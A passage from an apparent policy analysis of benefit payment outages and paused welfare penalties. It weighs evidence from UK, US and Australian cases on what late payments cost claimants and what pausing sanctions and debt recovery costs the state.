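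Sanctions that staff had already processed stayed in force. This was partly reasonable, since the attack could not have caused an appointment missed in October. But a claimant sanctioned that week could not use her journal to explain herself or ask for a review, and the payment run, which continued as normal, still deducted the sanction from her next payment. The DWP could have postponed these deductions until claimants could respond online, then taken them from a later payment if the decisions stood.

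The DWP could backdate most claims to the day people first tried to claim, but Personal Independence Payment and two other disability benefits do not allow backdating. For example, a disabled man entitled to £100 a week who could not claim online on Friday 27 November, and got through by phone only the following Wednesday, would permanently lose five days' benefit, about £71.

On 3 December, *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* (Peters, 2026) reported a broader assurance that nobody would lose money for what they could not do while the service was down. That is hard to reconcile with the rule on disability benefits. The DWP could reply that people could always have phoned, but this assumes they got an answer. Citizens Advice evidently thought they might not, since it told callers to note the time of each attempt and how long they waited.

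It gave similar advice to people trying to claim online, telling them to try every day and keep a record. The department promised not to penalise people for its own outage, but claimants still had reason to collect evidence in case of a dispute. The DWP could have spared them much of this work by treating every claim made in the week after the sites returned as if it had arrived on 27 November, unless there was reason to doubt it. Some people would then have received a few days' benefit they were not due.

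The cost of such a concession, and of the outage as a whole, is unknown. Andrew Snowden, a Conservative MP, asked for an estimate, and the Department for Work and Pensions replied on 3 December that it had not made one (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

### Earlier failures that did and did not delay money

The DWP has previously acknowledged delays caused by faults in the payments themselves. In Hansard's *HC Deb 22 July 2004 vol 424 c425W* (2004), a minister admitted that automated payments had been late four times in the previous year. Some people on Disability Living Allowance waited two extra banking days on one occasion and one extra day on another. The other two failures delayed some jobseekers' and income support payments by one banking day.

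In a larger failure in 2013, what the department called an administrative error left more than 32,000 people without money due on Christmas Eve. The Independent's *Tens of thousands of benefit claimants not paid* reported that they would receive it on Friday 27 December. Most were waiting for a one-off payment, such as a crisis loan, or for their first payment of a benefit, and others were waiting for arrears. This is the best reason to take the 2026 warning about manual payments seriously, because people who are not yet on the regular payment run can get nothing even when that run works.

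The Universal Credit outage of summer 2016 seems to have been much milder. On 12 September, the minister Damian Hinds told MPs that an outage had affected 24 of Britain's 712 jobcentres, and that none of the claimants concerned had been paid late (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2016). He did not give its date, but he probably meant the August outage, because an MP had tabled the question on 2 September and his department gave the same answer to a companion question on Parallel Parliament that referred to a "recent server issue" with the Universal Credit portal.

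Those 24 jobcentres were a small share of the total partly because the DWP was still introducing the online version of Universal Credit a few offices at a time. The same fault would reach far more people today. The minister's statement about payments is specific and there is no evidence against it, so the 2016 outage belongs with those that blocked access without stopping payments.

The Canary's *DWP systems crash countless PIP claimants have not been paid* (2022) collected reports on Monday 5 December 2022 that Personal Independence Payment had not arrived. The organiser of some Facebook groups for claimants said hundreds of members were affected. In a poll by the consumer journalist Martin Lewis, 5.6 per cent of just over 5,600 people, or about 315, said their payment was late.

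The poll can't show how common the problem was, as the article accepts. People with a missing payment had more reason to answer, and some would have had a late payment that day for other reasons. One claimant said a call centre worker had told them that payments staff thought they had fixed a problem on Friday and discovered only on Monday that they had not. This is hearsay, but it fits the Bacs timetable, since Monday's file was due the previous Thursday and a repair on Friday would have come too late. Some people almost certainly went unpaid that Monday, but it is unclear how many or for how long.

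Cyber attacks on local councils, which run housing benefit for people who do not get help with rent through Universal Credit, have interrupted payments more directly. Hackney, a London borough, was attacked on 11 October 2020 and could not pay housing benefit the following week, according to Cluley's *Hackney Council can't pay housing benefit after cyber attack*. After an attack in November 2025, the housing association Octavia told its tenants in *Cyber attack on several London councils* (2025) that Kensington and Chelsea could not "process" any housing benefit. That might mean the council could not pay anyone, or only that it could not handle new claims and changes, so the notice does not establish that tenants missed a payment.

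The Hackney attack also left some people with out-of-date awards for months. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *London Borough of Hackney (20 010 923)* describes the case of one of them, Miss B, who told the council on 2 October that her son now received Disability Living Allowance. She sent proof a week later, two days before the attack. In February 2021 the council still could not say when it would process the change, and advised her to keep paying her usual council tax. Miss B objected that the usual amount was wrong because it did not take her son's award into account.

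## What a late payment costs a household

For a household with almost no savings, the harm from a late payment tends to grow faster than the delay. A claimant whose £900 payment arrives one day late may hardly notice, but if it arrives two months late, she may by then have skipped meals, fallen behind with the rent and borrowed at interest.

### Why the second week is worse than the first

Joan's £900 is due on 9 December. Suppose she has £100 in her account that morning, spends £20 a day on food, fares and heating, and must pay her rent on the 15th. Her next wages come at the end of the month.

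If the DWP pays her two days late, she spends £40 of her balance and nothing else changes. If it pays seven days late, her money runs out after the 13th, so she has two days with nothing to spend and pays her rent a day late. If it pays fourteen days late, she has nine days with nothing to spend and pays her rent eight days late. Doubling the delay from seven days to fourteen more than quadruples the number of days she has no money.

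If Joan's account were empty, she would be without money for as long as the payment was late. The harm would probably still accelerate, because people first give up what they will miss least. She might walk to work for a few days, then turn the heating off, then skip meals. Other costs begin on a particular date, such as a late fee or a second month's unpaid rent.

The harm also depends on whether she knows when the money will come. If the DWP told her on the 9th to expect it on the 23rd, she could spread her £100 over the fortnight at about £7 a day. If she expects it every morning, she'll probably go on spending £20 a day until she has nothing left.

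### A short delay that cost little

The best evidence that a late payment can be almost harmless comes from the US government shutdown of October 2013. *How Individuals Respond to a Liquidity Shock* (Gelman, Kariv and colleagues, 2015) used records from a banking app to follow federal employees whose pay for one fortnight was about 40 per cent short. The government made up the shortfall two weeks later. The comparison group was mostly people outside the federal government who were paid on the same dates.

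These employees typically had enough in the bank for eight days of ordinary spending, and the third of them with the lowest balances typically had nothing left the day before payday. Their spending fell by 58 cents for every dollar of delayed pay.

But that figure includes bills they only postponed. Many paid their mortgage later in October instead of early in the month, which cost them nothing, and others put off credit card payments. The researchers found no significant rise in late fees or interest on the cards. Some of the fall was a real cut in spending, since they also spent much less on fast food and coffee.

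Households covered nearly half of the missing pay by running down their bank balances, and about a sixth by delaying mortgage payments, card payments and transfers. Of these two options, a claimant who reaches payday with an empty account has only the second, and may not have a mortgage or a credit card either.

The employees also received 60 per cent of their pay and had good reason to expect the rest, because the House of Representatives had voted for back pay before the reduced pay arrived. If the DWP missed Joan's payment in December, she would lose £900 of her £1,300 monthly income, or 69 per cent. Gelman and colleagues warn that postponing debts may not work if the delay is longer. One of them, Steven Tadelis, told the Washington Examiner that "the picture changes" after more than a couple of weeks, or if workers never get the money back.

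The findings probably apply to claimants when the delay is very short and the agency can name the new payment date, as with the British payments that came one or two banking days late in 2003–04. They are much weaker evidence that someone living on benefits could get through a fortnight without them.

### Two months without unemployment benefit

Delays to American unemployment benefits were much longer in spring 2020, when state agencies received more claims than they could process because of the pandemic. JPMorgan Chase (2020) studied 19,708 customers who received wages in early March and none by late April. They lost their jobs at around the same time, but their first benefit payment arrived in late March, late April or late May, depending on the customer. The bank compared the money leaving their accounts with the money leaving the accounts of customers still in work, because almost everybody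 was spending less that spring.

At its lowest, spending was 2 per cent below that of the workers for people who received benefits in late March, and 20 per cent below for those who waited until late May. Dividing the 18-point gap by eight weeks gives the bank's estimate that each extra week of delay cut spending by about 2.25 percentage points.

We can't tell from an average calculated from two end points whether the eighth week was worse than the first. Much of the cut may come early. In a broader group who also received their first benefits in late May, spending had already fallen 15 per cent relative to the workers by the end of March, though some of that group had not yet lost their jobs. Even if spending falls at once and then stays level, a family that spends a fifth less for eight weeks goes without twice as much as one that does so for four, and has twice as long to fall behind on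 its bills.

Spending rose sharply when the late payments arrived, which suggests that people had cut back because they were short of cash rather than by choice. A federal supplement of $600 a week also made those payments unusually large.

The bank thinks its figures understate how much benefits affect spending. Everyone in the sample had earned at least $12,000 in each of the previous two years and received benefits by direct deposit, whereas most unemployment benefit in the United States goes onto prepaid cards. Poorer claimants would probably have cut back more. But account withdrawals include transfers to other banks, and people whose claims took longest may have differed in other ways from those paid promptly.

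Ganong and Noel (2019), in *Consumer Spending During Unemployment*, found that spending drops sharply when unemployment benefits run out, even though claimants know the date in advance. Unlike the federal employees of 2013, who could expect to recover their money, these claimants knew their benefit was ending. An agency that announces a halt a month ahead should therefore not assume that people will save for it.

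### Food benefits that came early, then late

Research on SNAP, the American food benefit, is more relevant to people who depend on a regular welfare payment. During the shutdown of 2018–19, the government could fund February's benefits only if states paid them by 20 January. Households received the usual amount early and had to make it last longer. In most of the states that kept their usual March payment dates, the gap between payments was 44 to 48 days.

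*Government Shutdown and SNAP Disbursements* (Marks, Prina and Gernhardt, 2023) measured the effect using shopping records that households scanned at home. It compared February with other months, 2019 with 2018, and SNAP-eligible households with those whose income was slightly too high to qualify. These comparisons remove seasonal changes and anything that affected both kinds of household equally.

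Eligible households spent $28.79 less in shops that February, a fall of 5.4 per cent. Most of the drop came in the last two weeks of the month, when spending fell by $23.50, or 8.9 per cent. The fall in the first two weeks was about $5, too small to distinguish from chance. Households also bought less fresh food, so stocking up in January can't easily explain the drop. The effect on actual recipients was probably larger, because the researchers could identify only households that appeared eligible, some of which did not receive SNAP.

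In November 2025, during another shutdown, SNAP payments were late, by about two weeks for many households. *Lasting impact* (2025) reports a survey of more than 8,900 SNAP households by Propel, which runs an app for benefit recipients, between 31 October and 4 December. As the payments lapsed, 72 per cent said they did not have enough food or money for their basic needs. After households had received all their money, 49 per cent still said so.

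Propel had no comparison group, and many of its users would have been short of money in an ordinary month. The fall of 23 percentage points is therefore a better guide to the effect of the missing payment than the 72 per cent. The share of households that had used a food pantry in the previous month also rose, from 32 per cent in August to as much as 47 per cent during the shutdown.

Adams, Figueroa and Bean (2026), in *SNAP recipients' experiences during the 2025 government shutdown*, asked 55 women caring for young children in South Carolina about a benefit delay of up to 14 days. Twenty-four had found new ways to get food, mostly from food banks and other community sources, and one described buying groceries in four instalments. The group was small and already at risk of going short of food, so its figures don't apply to SNAP recipients in general. Adams and colleagues also cite a national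 survey in which food insecurity rose from 13.3 per cent in October to 16 per cent in November, the steepest monthly increase of 2025.

Some households reacted before they had gone without a payment. *SNAP Spending in 2026*, by the market research firm Numerator, reports that weekly grocery spending by SNAP households fell from $233 in early October to $210 by the week of the 26th. Fear of losing the benefit may explain only part of this, because SNAP households normally spend less as the month goes on. One of the women in South Carolina instead used her October benefits sooner than she wanted to, because she had heard that her card might not work in November.

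### The wait for a first Universal Credit payment

New Universal Credit claimants wait five weeks for their first payment even when nothing goes wrong. *Universal Credit: getting to first payment* (National Audit Office, 2020) reports that in 2019 the DWP paid all or part of 312,000 new claims late, by an average of three weeks beyond the normal five. About 105,000 households waited around 11 weeks or more for full payment.

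Rent arrears are the best-documented consequence. DWP research with eight housing associations found that tenants' arrears usually began before they claimed, then rose faster until the first payment. The Work and Pensions Committee (2020), in *Universal Credit: the wait for a first payment*, reports that average arrears peaked 13 weeks after the claim. Neil Couling, the official responsible for Universal Credit, said they rose from about four weeks' rent to six and a half. Over about the next year, arrears fell back to roughly their level at the date of the claim, partly because the DWP had begun paying many tenants' rent straight to their landlords.

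Couling disputed that Universal Credit had caused the increase. He argued that people often claim after losing a job or separating from a partner, and that those events create debt by themselves. Some arrears began before the claim, which supports his argument, and the research had no comparison group of tenants who had suffered similar setbacks but received their money at once. Still, arrears rose faster after the claim, as one would expect if people were waiting for money to pay the rent. The wait probably adds to arrears, but nobody can say how much of the extra two and a half weeks' rent it accounts for.

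Few of these tenants could have covered the gap themselves. A survey of 3,000 tenants in England, cited to the committee by the National Housing Federation, found that 84 per cent did not have the equivalent of a month's wages to tide them over. More than half had struggled to pay for food, gas and electricity. Charities and researchers also gave the committee evidence of greater food bank use and psychological distress among Universal Credit claimants, but they compared Universal Credit as a whole with the older benefits, so their evidence can't isolate the effect of the wait.

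An advance, in effect an interest-free loan, is supposed to make the wait manageable. *Listen and learn* (Clegg, Judge and colleagues, 2026) found that only 56 per cent of new claimants took one in 2024–25. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research body, doubts in its *Universal credit review* (2026) that the other 44 per cent were all better off without one. Some had not heard of advances and others disliked debt, and some of these people then fell behind on bills or borrowed elsewhere. If a halt stopped payments, an emergency loan that people had to request would probably miss many of the same claimants.

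### What back pay can and cannot repair

When Joan's £900 arrives on 23 December, she can pay the rent and put £100 back in her account. If she borrowed £180 on the 14th to cover the nine days, at, say, 0.8 per cent a day, she also owes about £13 in interest. Back pay does not cover that, so she has to take it from money meant for January. A woman in Florida told Propel that she had bought groceries with money set aside for bills, and was paying late penalties after the shutdown had ended.

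If a late payment leads to charges, an agency could refund them to people who kept the paperwork. But this would compensate a claimant who borrowed to buy food and give nothing to one who went hungry instead.

Some of the harm is not financial. Marks and colleagues cite research linking the days before a SNAP payment, when food money is lowest, to worse test scores, more emergency room visits and more domestic violence. Back pay cannot change a child's exam result or recover a flat that the landlord has let to somebody else.

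Care is even harder to replace. An agency could give a disabled man extra hours of care after a halt, but those hours would not heal an injury from a fall he had while managing without help. It could repay a relative who took unpaid leave to look after him, if the programme allows it. The studies of late wages and benefits do not measure these harms, so they provide little evidence about people such as the applicants left without home care in Arkansas.

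### Why there is no reliable figure per pound

The evidence doesn't support a figure, or even a range, for the harm done by each pound paid late. The spending studies come closest. Federal employees cut their spending by 58 cents per dollar of delayed pay. In the SNAP study, the fall of $28.79 against an average monthly benefit of about $225 equals 13 cents per dollar. If these figures measured harm, each late dollar would hurt federal employees more than four times as much as families on food benefits, which is hard to believe. The first figure includes postponed mortgage payments, while the second comes from households that had received their money early or did not receive SNAP at all.

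Counting only fees and interest gives a figure that is easier to compare, but it leaves out most of the harm. The federal employees' extra card charges were too small to detect. Someone who borrowed £900 for two weeks at 0.8 per cent a day would pay about £101, or 11p per pound borrowed. A claimant who could not borrow and skipped meals instead would be counted as having no cost.

The DWP does not seem to have collected data that might narrow the gap. According to Big Issue's *DWP fails to test benefits delay that 'starves people into getting jobs'*, the department told a Glasgow charity that it held no information on how the five-week wait affected poverty and food insecurity. Clegg and colleagues estimate that it would cost about £500 million a year to ease the wait through better advice about advances, easier backdating and crisis grants, but this figure does not measure the harm the wait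 causes.

A single rate would be misleading even with perfect data, because the harm depends so much on how long each person waits. Suppose an agency could either pay fourteen people like Joan one day late or pay one of them fourteen days late. A fixed charge per pound per day would count these as equally harmful, since £12,600 delayed for one day is charged the same as £900 delayed for fourteen. But each of the fourteen could get through the day on a £100 balance, while the one paid a fortnight late would have no money for nine days. An agency deciding how long it can safely stop a payment run would do better to estimate how many claimants will run out of cash, and how many will miss their rent, on each day of the halt.

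## Pausing sanctions and cancellations: Australia's jobseeker penalties

Suspending a claimant's payment leaves them without money, just as a late payment does. Halting suspensions, sanctions and cancellations should therefore spare claimants much of that harm, at a modest cost to the state. Australia partly tested this idea. Between July 2024 and July 2025, it stopped reducing and cancelling the payments of jobseekers who broke their conditions, because it had found or suspected that these decisions were unlawful. But it still let job agencies suspend payments, which is the step at which jobseekers first stop receiving money.

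### From a missed appointment to a cancelled claim

The Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF) is the set of rules and software that Australia has used since July 2018 to penalise jobseekers who do not complete compulsory tasks. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and Services Australia pays the benefits. Private and charitable job agencies, called providers, set the tasks for most people and make many of the early decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that about 700,000 people were in Workforce Australia, the national employment service, in May 2025.

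Daniel Reid, a hypothetical jobseeker, is single and receives A$800 a fortnight, less than the A$978 the Ombudsman cites as the poverty line for a single adult. On Monday 2 November 2026, he misses an appointment with his provider that his job plan requires. Under the rules DEWR now applies, he has five business days to give a valid reason or re-engage. If he does neither, the system suspends his payment and notifies him of a "reconnection requirement", a task he must complete to get it back. If he completes the task or gives a valid reason within four weeks, he receives all the money withheld. Otherwise the agencies may cancel his payment, and he would usually have to make a new claim.

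A second set of penalties depends on how often he fails to meet his requirements. If Daniel had no valid reason for missing the appointment, he gets a demerit and moves from the Green Zone to the Warning Zone. After three demerits, his provider interviews him to check whether his tasks are suitable. After five, Services Australia makes its own assessment. If it finds that he can do the tasks, he enters the Penalty Zone, and if not, he returns to the Green Zone.

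In the Penalty Zone, Daniel would lose one week's payment (A$400) for his first failure without a reasonable excuse and two weeks' payment (A$800) for his second. After a third, Services Australia would cancel his payment and he could not be paid for four weeks, losing another A$1,600. He would not get any of the A$2,800 back, because these are sanctions.

He could also lose four weeks' payment without any demerits, either for refusing a suitable job (legally a "work refusal failure") or for leaving a job voluntarily or being dismissed for misconduct (an "unemployment failure").

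### The discretion the software left out

Until 2022, Services Australia had to reduce or cancel the payment of anyone in the Penalty Zone who again failed to meet a requirement without a reasonable excuse. An official decided whether the excuse was reasonable and recorded the failure, and the software then cancelled the payment automatically.

On 8 April 2022 an amendment changed "must" to "may" in the rule on cancelling payments, so officials had to decide whether cancellation was appropriate even if the jobseeker's excuse was poor. Parliament's explanatory papers gave the example of somebody who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day. Neither agency changed its procedures or software, so payments still stopped as soon as an official recorded the failure. The Ombudsman found these cancellations unlawful. By July 2024 they had affected 964 people.

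DEWR had told Services Australia that the amendment was meant to support existing practice. In April 2021 Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must", but it seems to have dropped the question after a meeting. Inside DEWR, the policy team thought the lawyers knew that the software cancelled payments automatically, while the lawyers thought the policy team understood the new wording, which they said was "never designed to support automation of decisions".

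Routine checks missed the error because both agencies assumed that the existing process was lawful. An automatic circuit breaker would probably have missed it too, because the software worked as its designers intended and its output would not have changed when the law changed. Outside lawyers who were advising DEWR on another matter warned of the error in September 2023.

DEWR then took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have acted in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk, but thought the March draft gave it enough reason to stop. By continuing the cancellations, DEWR left jobseekers to bear the risk that it was wrong.

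That delay saved very little money. The 964 cancellations averaged about 36 a month, so if they were evenly spread, a pause in September 2023 would have spared about 350 people. Four weeks' payment for each of them at Daniel's rate would have come to around A$560,000. The state has since had to repay much of the money. The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) says it had repaid A$872,963.80 to 604 people, an average of about A$1,445.

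### Five pauses in a year

The cancellations DEWR paused in July 2024 were one of several ways people could lose a payment. DEWR halted the others as reviewers found more faults or raised more doubts. The dates in the table come from DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework decisions and information for participants*, and the reasons come from its other statements and the Ombudsman.

| Paused | Power | Reason | Position in early December 2026 |
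|---|---|---|---|
| 4 July 2024 | Cancelling payments for repeated failures | Software left no room for discretion | Still paused |
| 24 September 2024 | Cancelling payments after four weeks without reconnecting | Software started the four weeks too early | Resumed 26 October 2026 |
| 5 March 2025 | Cancelling or barring payments for unemployment failures | Legal and computer reviews; possible lack of discretion | Still paused |
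| 6 March 2025 | Reducing payments for repeated failures | Legal and computer reviews | Still paused |
| 5 July 2025 | Suspending payments for refusing work | Precaution while DEWR checked the process against the law | Resumed 26 October 2026 |
| 5 July 2025 | Cancelling payments for refusing work | The same precaution; possible lack of discretion | Still paused |

DEWR became more willing to halt penalties over time. It took ten months to halt the first cancellations, but by July 2025 it had paused decisions about refused jobs before establishing whether those decisions were unlawful. DEWR's *Payment suspension and cancellation decisions for work refusal failures* calls this pause precautionary.

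Pausing one power at a time did not prevent every wrongful cancellation. After the July 2024 decision, the system used the four-week reconnection rule to automatically cancel the payments of 45 people who should have kept them. Tens of thousands of payments a year were cancelled under that rule, so the July pause was presumably meant to protect these 45 people. DEWR's compensation scheme covers cancellations made up to the end of 2025, well after the pauses began, which suggests that the department wanted to allow for other wrongful cancellations during the pauses.

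DEWR also did not publicly announce the pause in July. ACOSS, the national council of welfare charities, heard about it at a briefing on 27 November 2024. ACOSS's *Immediate Action in response to potential illegality of Targeted Compliance Framework* (2024), a letter to the minister, puts the number of people affected at up to 1,000. So for nearly five months, people whose payments had already stopped did not know they might have grounds to challenge the decision.

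### The suspensions that continued

The only suspensions DEWR paused were those for refusing work. Throughout the pauses, a jobseeker who missed an appointment or did not apply for enough jobs could still have his payment put on hold. In June 2026 Shepparton News described the system as having been "paused since 2025", which was true of the penalties later in the process but not of ordinary suspensions, the step most jobseekers were likely to encounter.

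Suppose Daniel loses his phone and sees no messages for six weeks after his suspension begins. Under the ordinary rules, the system could cancel his payment after four weeks. He would then have to claim again, and would probably lose most or all of the A$2,400 he would otherwise have received. With cancellations paused, his claim would stay open, so he could reconnect in the sixth week and collect the full amount. In both cases he would go six weeks without an income, so the pause would not help him pay his rent on time.

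Suspensions were also far more common than the penalties DEWR had first stopped. Suspensions affected nearly 240,000 people in Workforce Australia every three months, according to ACOSS's *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report*. The Antipoverty Centre, a campaign group run by people on benefits, says providers issued 504,000 suspension notices between April and June 2025 and 618,000 in the next three months. The number of notices overstates the number of missed payments, because some people receive several notices and those who respond in time may not miss any money.

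The 23 per cent increase is hard to attribute to the pauses, because the main cancellation powers had already been paused for at least nine months when it began. If jobseekers had stopped cooperating once they could no longer lose their claims, notices would probably have risen earlier. The pauses could still have caused the increase, though, since many people may not have heard about them until 2025.

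The best argument for treating suspensions differently is that officials can reverse them. A person who reconnects within a day or two gets everything back and may not notice a delay. Reversibility is much less reassuring for someone who has no savings and is suspended for a fortnight. The argument also assumes that providers suspend the right people, and the official reviews gave little reason to be confident that they do.

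Deloitte, the consultancy DEWR hired to check the software, reported in 2025 that it could give no assurance about the system's decisions. According to ACOSS, Deloitte also found that the system applied suspensions automatically "without sufficient safeguards". Deloitte later had to correct some footnotes and references, but its main conclusion matches the Commonwealth Ombudsman's. In a second report, the Ombudsman found that DEWR's oversight of providers' decisions was poor and not transparent. The Point reports that the Ombudsman was also concerned by how often officials overturned those decisions.

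Antipoverty Centre's *Employment secretary admits to questionable legality of Centrelink payment penalties* pointed out that it was inconsistent for DEWR's head to stop decisions by public servants because they might be unlawful while apparently still fully trusting decisions by contracted providers. (Centrelink is the name under which Services Australia pays benefits.) The criticism is persuasive. If DEWR was worried about the consequences of ending all suspensions, it could have let providers record failures but required an official to approve each suspension before it took effect.

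### Were 310,000 cancellations unlawful?

A timing error accounts for most of the unlawful cancellations. The law gives a suspended jobseeker four weeks to respond from the day he is notified of his reconnection requirement. The software counted the four weeks from the day it notified him of the original failure, which the Ombudsman says cost him two days. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* dates the problem to 7 December 2020 and accepts that the system generally cancelled payments too early.

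Economic Justice Australia (EJA), which represents community legal centres that specialise in social security, estimates that roughly 310,000 people had their payments cancelled illegally. The Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), a joint statement, includes this estimate and also says these rules led to more than 80,000 cancellations in a single year. The two figures are consistent, since 310,000 cancellations over the roughly 46 months between December 2020 and the pause in September 2024 would be about 81,000 a year. EJA therefore seems to have counted practically every cancellation under the reconnection rule as illegal, on the grounds that the system made all of them early.

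This is a reasonable way to count unlawful decisions but a poor way to count people who lost money they needed. The error harmed someone who would have reconnected on the 27th day, but probably not someone who had started a full-time job and forgotten to close his claim. The total may also include some people more than once.

DEWR's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program* says the department contacted people up to four times before cancelling their payments, and that a large majority of those who did not reconnect reported being employed three months later. DEWR concludes that many may have suffered no detriment.

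But someone in work three months later could still have had no income on the day the payment stopped, and may have taken the first job available because of it. The people who told DEWR about their employment may also have been doing better than those it could not reach. Even if 90 per cent of EJA's 310,000 did not need the money, the other 31,000 would still be more than 30 times the 964 people whose cases prompted the original pause. Nobody has published a count of those who would have reconnected in the two missing days.

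### What DEWR required before restarting

Simon Duggan, DEWR's secretary, said he had to be satisfied that both the software and the way people made decisions would work as intended and comply with the law before a power was switched back on (Duggan, 2026, *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*). The October restart depended on successful testing and better guidance for staff.

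Before restarting, DEWR corrected the four-week timer and rewrote its notices to explain what people had to do and by when, and how to seek a review. Provider staff must now complete training before they can use the penalty functions. They must also declare that they are satisfied a jobseeker refused suitable work before they suspend the jobseeker's payment for that reason.

DEWR also cleared all recorded failures and lifted every active suspension. Otherwise, people who had been suspended for months could have lost their claims soon after the restart because of failures they had forgotten or that providers had recorded under the old process. Lifting the suspensions also returned money to people who might otherwise have stayed suspended.

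DEWR first restarted its busiest cancellation power, the reconnection rule, which had produced over 80,000 cancellations in a year, while the penalty for repeated failures had produced an average of about 430. It probably did so because the reconnection fault was easier to fix. Programmers can correct a date in software, but proper discretion requires trained officials with enough time to look at each case. Duggan promises human decision-makers for the other powers and expects those powers to restart in the first quarter of 2027.

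The government had described these safeguards more broadly a year earlier. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) said officials would consider a person's circumstances, including the risk of homelessness and any family violence, before "any decision" to reduce or cancel a payment for failing compulsory tasks. The Antipoverty Centre's *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026) complains that the October restart allows the system to cancel payments without human oversight. DEWR might answer that its promise was about the original failure, and that it cancels these payments because people do not reconnect. That distinction would not help a jobseeker who did not reconnect because she had just fled a violent partner.

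In their joint statement of 19 October, the groups also said that callers to the national helpline routinely waited more than three hours, which is a serious obstacle when a jobseeker has five business days to prevent a suspension. They said DEWR had not answered their questions about whether suspensions themselves were lawful. The national legal service for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people added that 46 per cent of those whose payments DEWR unlawfully cancelled between April 2022 and July 2024 were Indigenous.

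Evidence could settle some of these concerns. DEWR's public account of the restart lists its repairs but gives no test results, error rates or helpline waiting times. Publishing those figures would let outsiders judge whether the reconnection rule now works. It would not satisfy the Antipoverty Centre or ACOSS, who think the penalties are wrong even if officials apply them correctly, and who want the government to abolish the TCF.

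ACOSS also objected that the Digital Protections Framework was still not in place. The 2022 law that created the discretion required DEWR's secretary to set rules for the digital services jobseekers use, covering natural justice, human rights, transparency, freedom from bias, privacy and accessibility. DEWR drafted the rules in 2022 and 2023. It postponed them after the royal commission into Robodebt, an earlier unlawful scheme for recovering welfare debts, so that they would match wider government reforms.

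The Ombudsman thought it would have been much better to adopt the framework and revise it later. DEWR consulted the public on a new draft in September 2026 and says it is considering the responses. The framework might not have prevented the error over discretion, but it would have given jobseekers some legal protection while the department repaired its software. The cancellations restarted without it, so jobseekers again had to rely on DEWR's own assurances.

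Most people who lost money before the pauses now have to apply for compensation. DEWR began sending invitations in batches in October 2026, though anyone affected can apply without one. A written statement will usually be enough to claim the missing benefit and up to A$250 in other losses, such as a late fee on a power bill. Larger claims need evidence, which may be hard to find several years later. The scheme also excludes distress that is not part of an injury or illness. The Ombudsman had already found the repayment process for the earlier group unfair, partly because the letters were vague.

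### What the pause cost

The Australian Government does not seem to have published any estimate of how much the pauses added to benefit spending or how they affected people's efforts to find work. In its December 2025 budget update, it set aside A$43.9 million over four years to repair the Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF) and compensate people. That is mostly a cost of the TCF's faults rather than of the pauses.

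Pausing the repeated-failure cancellations almost certainly cost little. About 430 people a year at A$1,600 each comes to around A$700,000 a year. The total would be higher if some of them would have stayed off benefits after the four weeks, but even several times that amount would be minor in a national benefits budget.

The cost of pausing the reconnection rule is harder to estimate, because the pause did not restart anyone's payments. People who had found work and never reconnected stayed suspended and received nothing, as they would have after a cancellation. The pause cost money only when people reconnected after more than four weeks and collected back pay. If one in ten of the 80,000 did so each year, and each received A$2,400 that they would have lost under cancellation, the cost would be A$19.2 million a year. The one in ten is a guess, which DEWR could replace with a real figure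 by counting the people who reconnected late during the pause.

The effect on job search is even less certain. Goldie, the chief executive of ACOSS, says cancellations do nothing to help people find work, but the joint statement cites no study for this. DEWR's figure on people employed after three months doesn't show that cancellations helped, because it isn't compared with a figure for similar people who kept their claims. Researchers could use the pause to make that comparison, between people who reached the four-week limit shortly before 24 September 2024 and people who reached it shortly after. Both groups would already have been suspended, so the comparison would measure only the effect of ending a claim, not the effect of stopping suspensions too.

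### A narrower pause in Medicaid

In the United States, regulators ordered a pause in 2023 that restored people's health insurance and stopped further terminations. Medicaid had kept almost everyone enrolled during the pandemic, but from April 2023 states could again remove people who no longer qualified or did not complete their renewal.

Federal rules require a state to try to renew each person's insurance using information it already holds, such as wage records, before it asks for a form. Some states' software applied this check to the whole household. Suppose a mother earns too much for the state to renew her automatically, but her son qualifies because the income limit for children is higher. The state should renew the son and send a form about his mother. Instead, the software sent a form covering both, and both lost their insurance if she did not return it.

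CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, wrote to every state about the error on 30 August 2023. It told states that had made the error to stop removing affected people for missing paperwork, restore those already removed, and correct their systems. On 21 September CMS announced that 29 states and Washington DC had reported the problem, and that nearly half a million people, many of them children, would get their cover back.

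This halt was much narrower than a ban on all terminations, because states could still end coverage for people they had properly found ineligible. It also dealt with past and future decisions at the same time. In Australia, by contrast, DEWR stopped cancelling payments under the reconnection rule in September 2024 but did not start inviting the people affected to claim compensation until October 2026.

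CMS had some advantages over DEWR. It was correcting the states' decisions, whereas DEWR had to admit its own mistake. CMS also helps pay for Medicaid, so states had a strong reason to comply. Insurance is easier to restore in bulk than a cancelled jobseeker's payment, because the agency does not have to work out each person's earnings in the meantime. But restoring insurance from the date it ended pays only for treatment that people received. A child whose mother cancelled an appointment in July because she thought they were uninsured would still have missed it.

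## Pausing debt recovery: what it costs the state

When a state stops collecting a debt, the debtor still owes the money. Suppose the DWP pauses deductions for three months while Joan Pickering is repaying her £450 overpayment at £60 a month. Each of her remaining repayments arrives three months late. At an interest rate of 4 per cent a year, the delay costs the state £4.50. The state loses far more if Joan dies or goes bankrupt in the meantime and it never recovers the rest.

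### The parts of the loss

A rough formula for the cost of a pause, C, is:

C = D(rt + u) + A − W

D is the debt due, r is the yearly interest rate, t is the length of the pause in years, and u is the share of the debt that becomes uncollectable because of the pause. A is the extra administrative cost, and W is what the state saves by avoiding wrongful collections.

D covers every repayment the pause delays, including those due after it ends. Joan misses only £180 of deductions during the pause, but all her later repayments are also three months late, so the calculation uses the full £450. D should exclude money people don't owe, because the state has no right to it.

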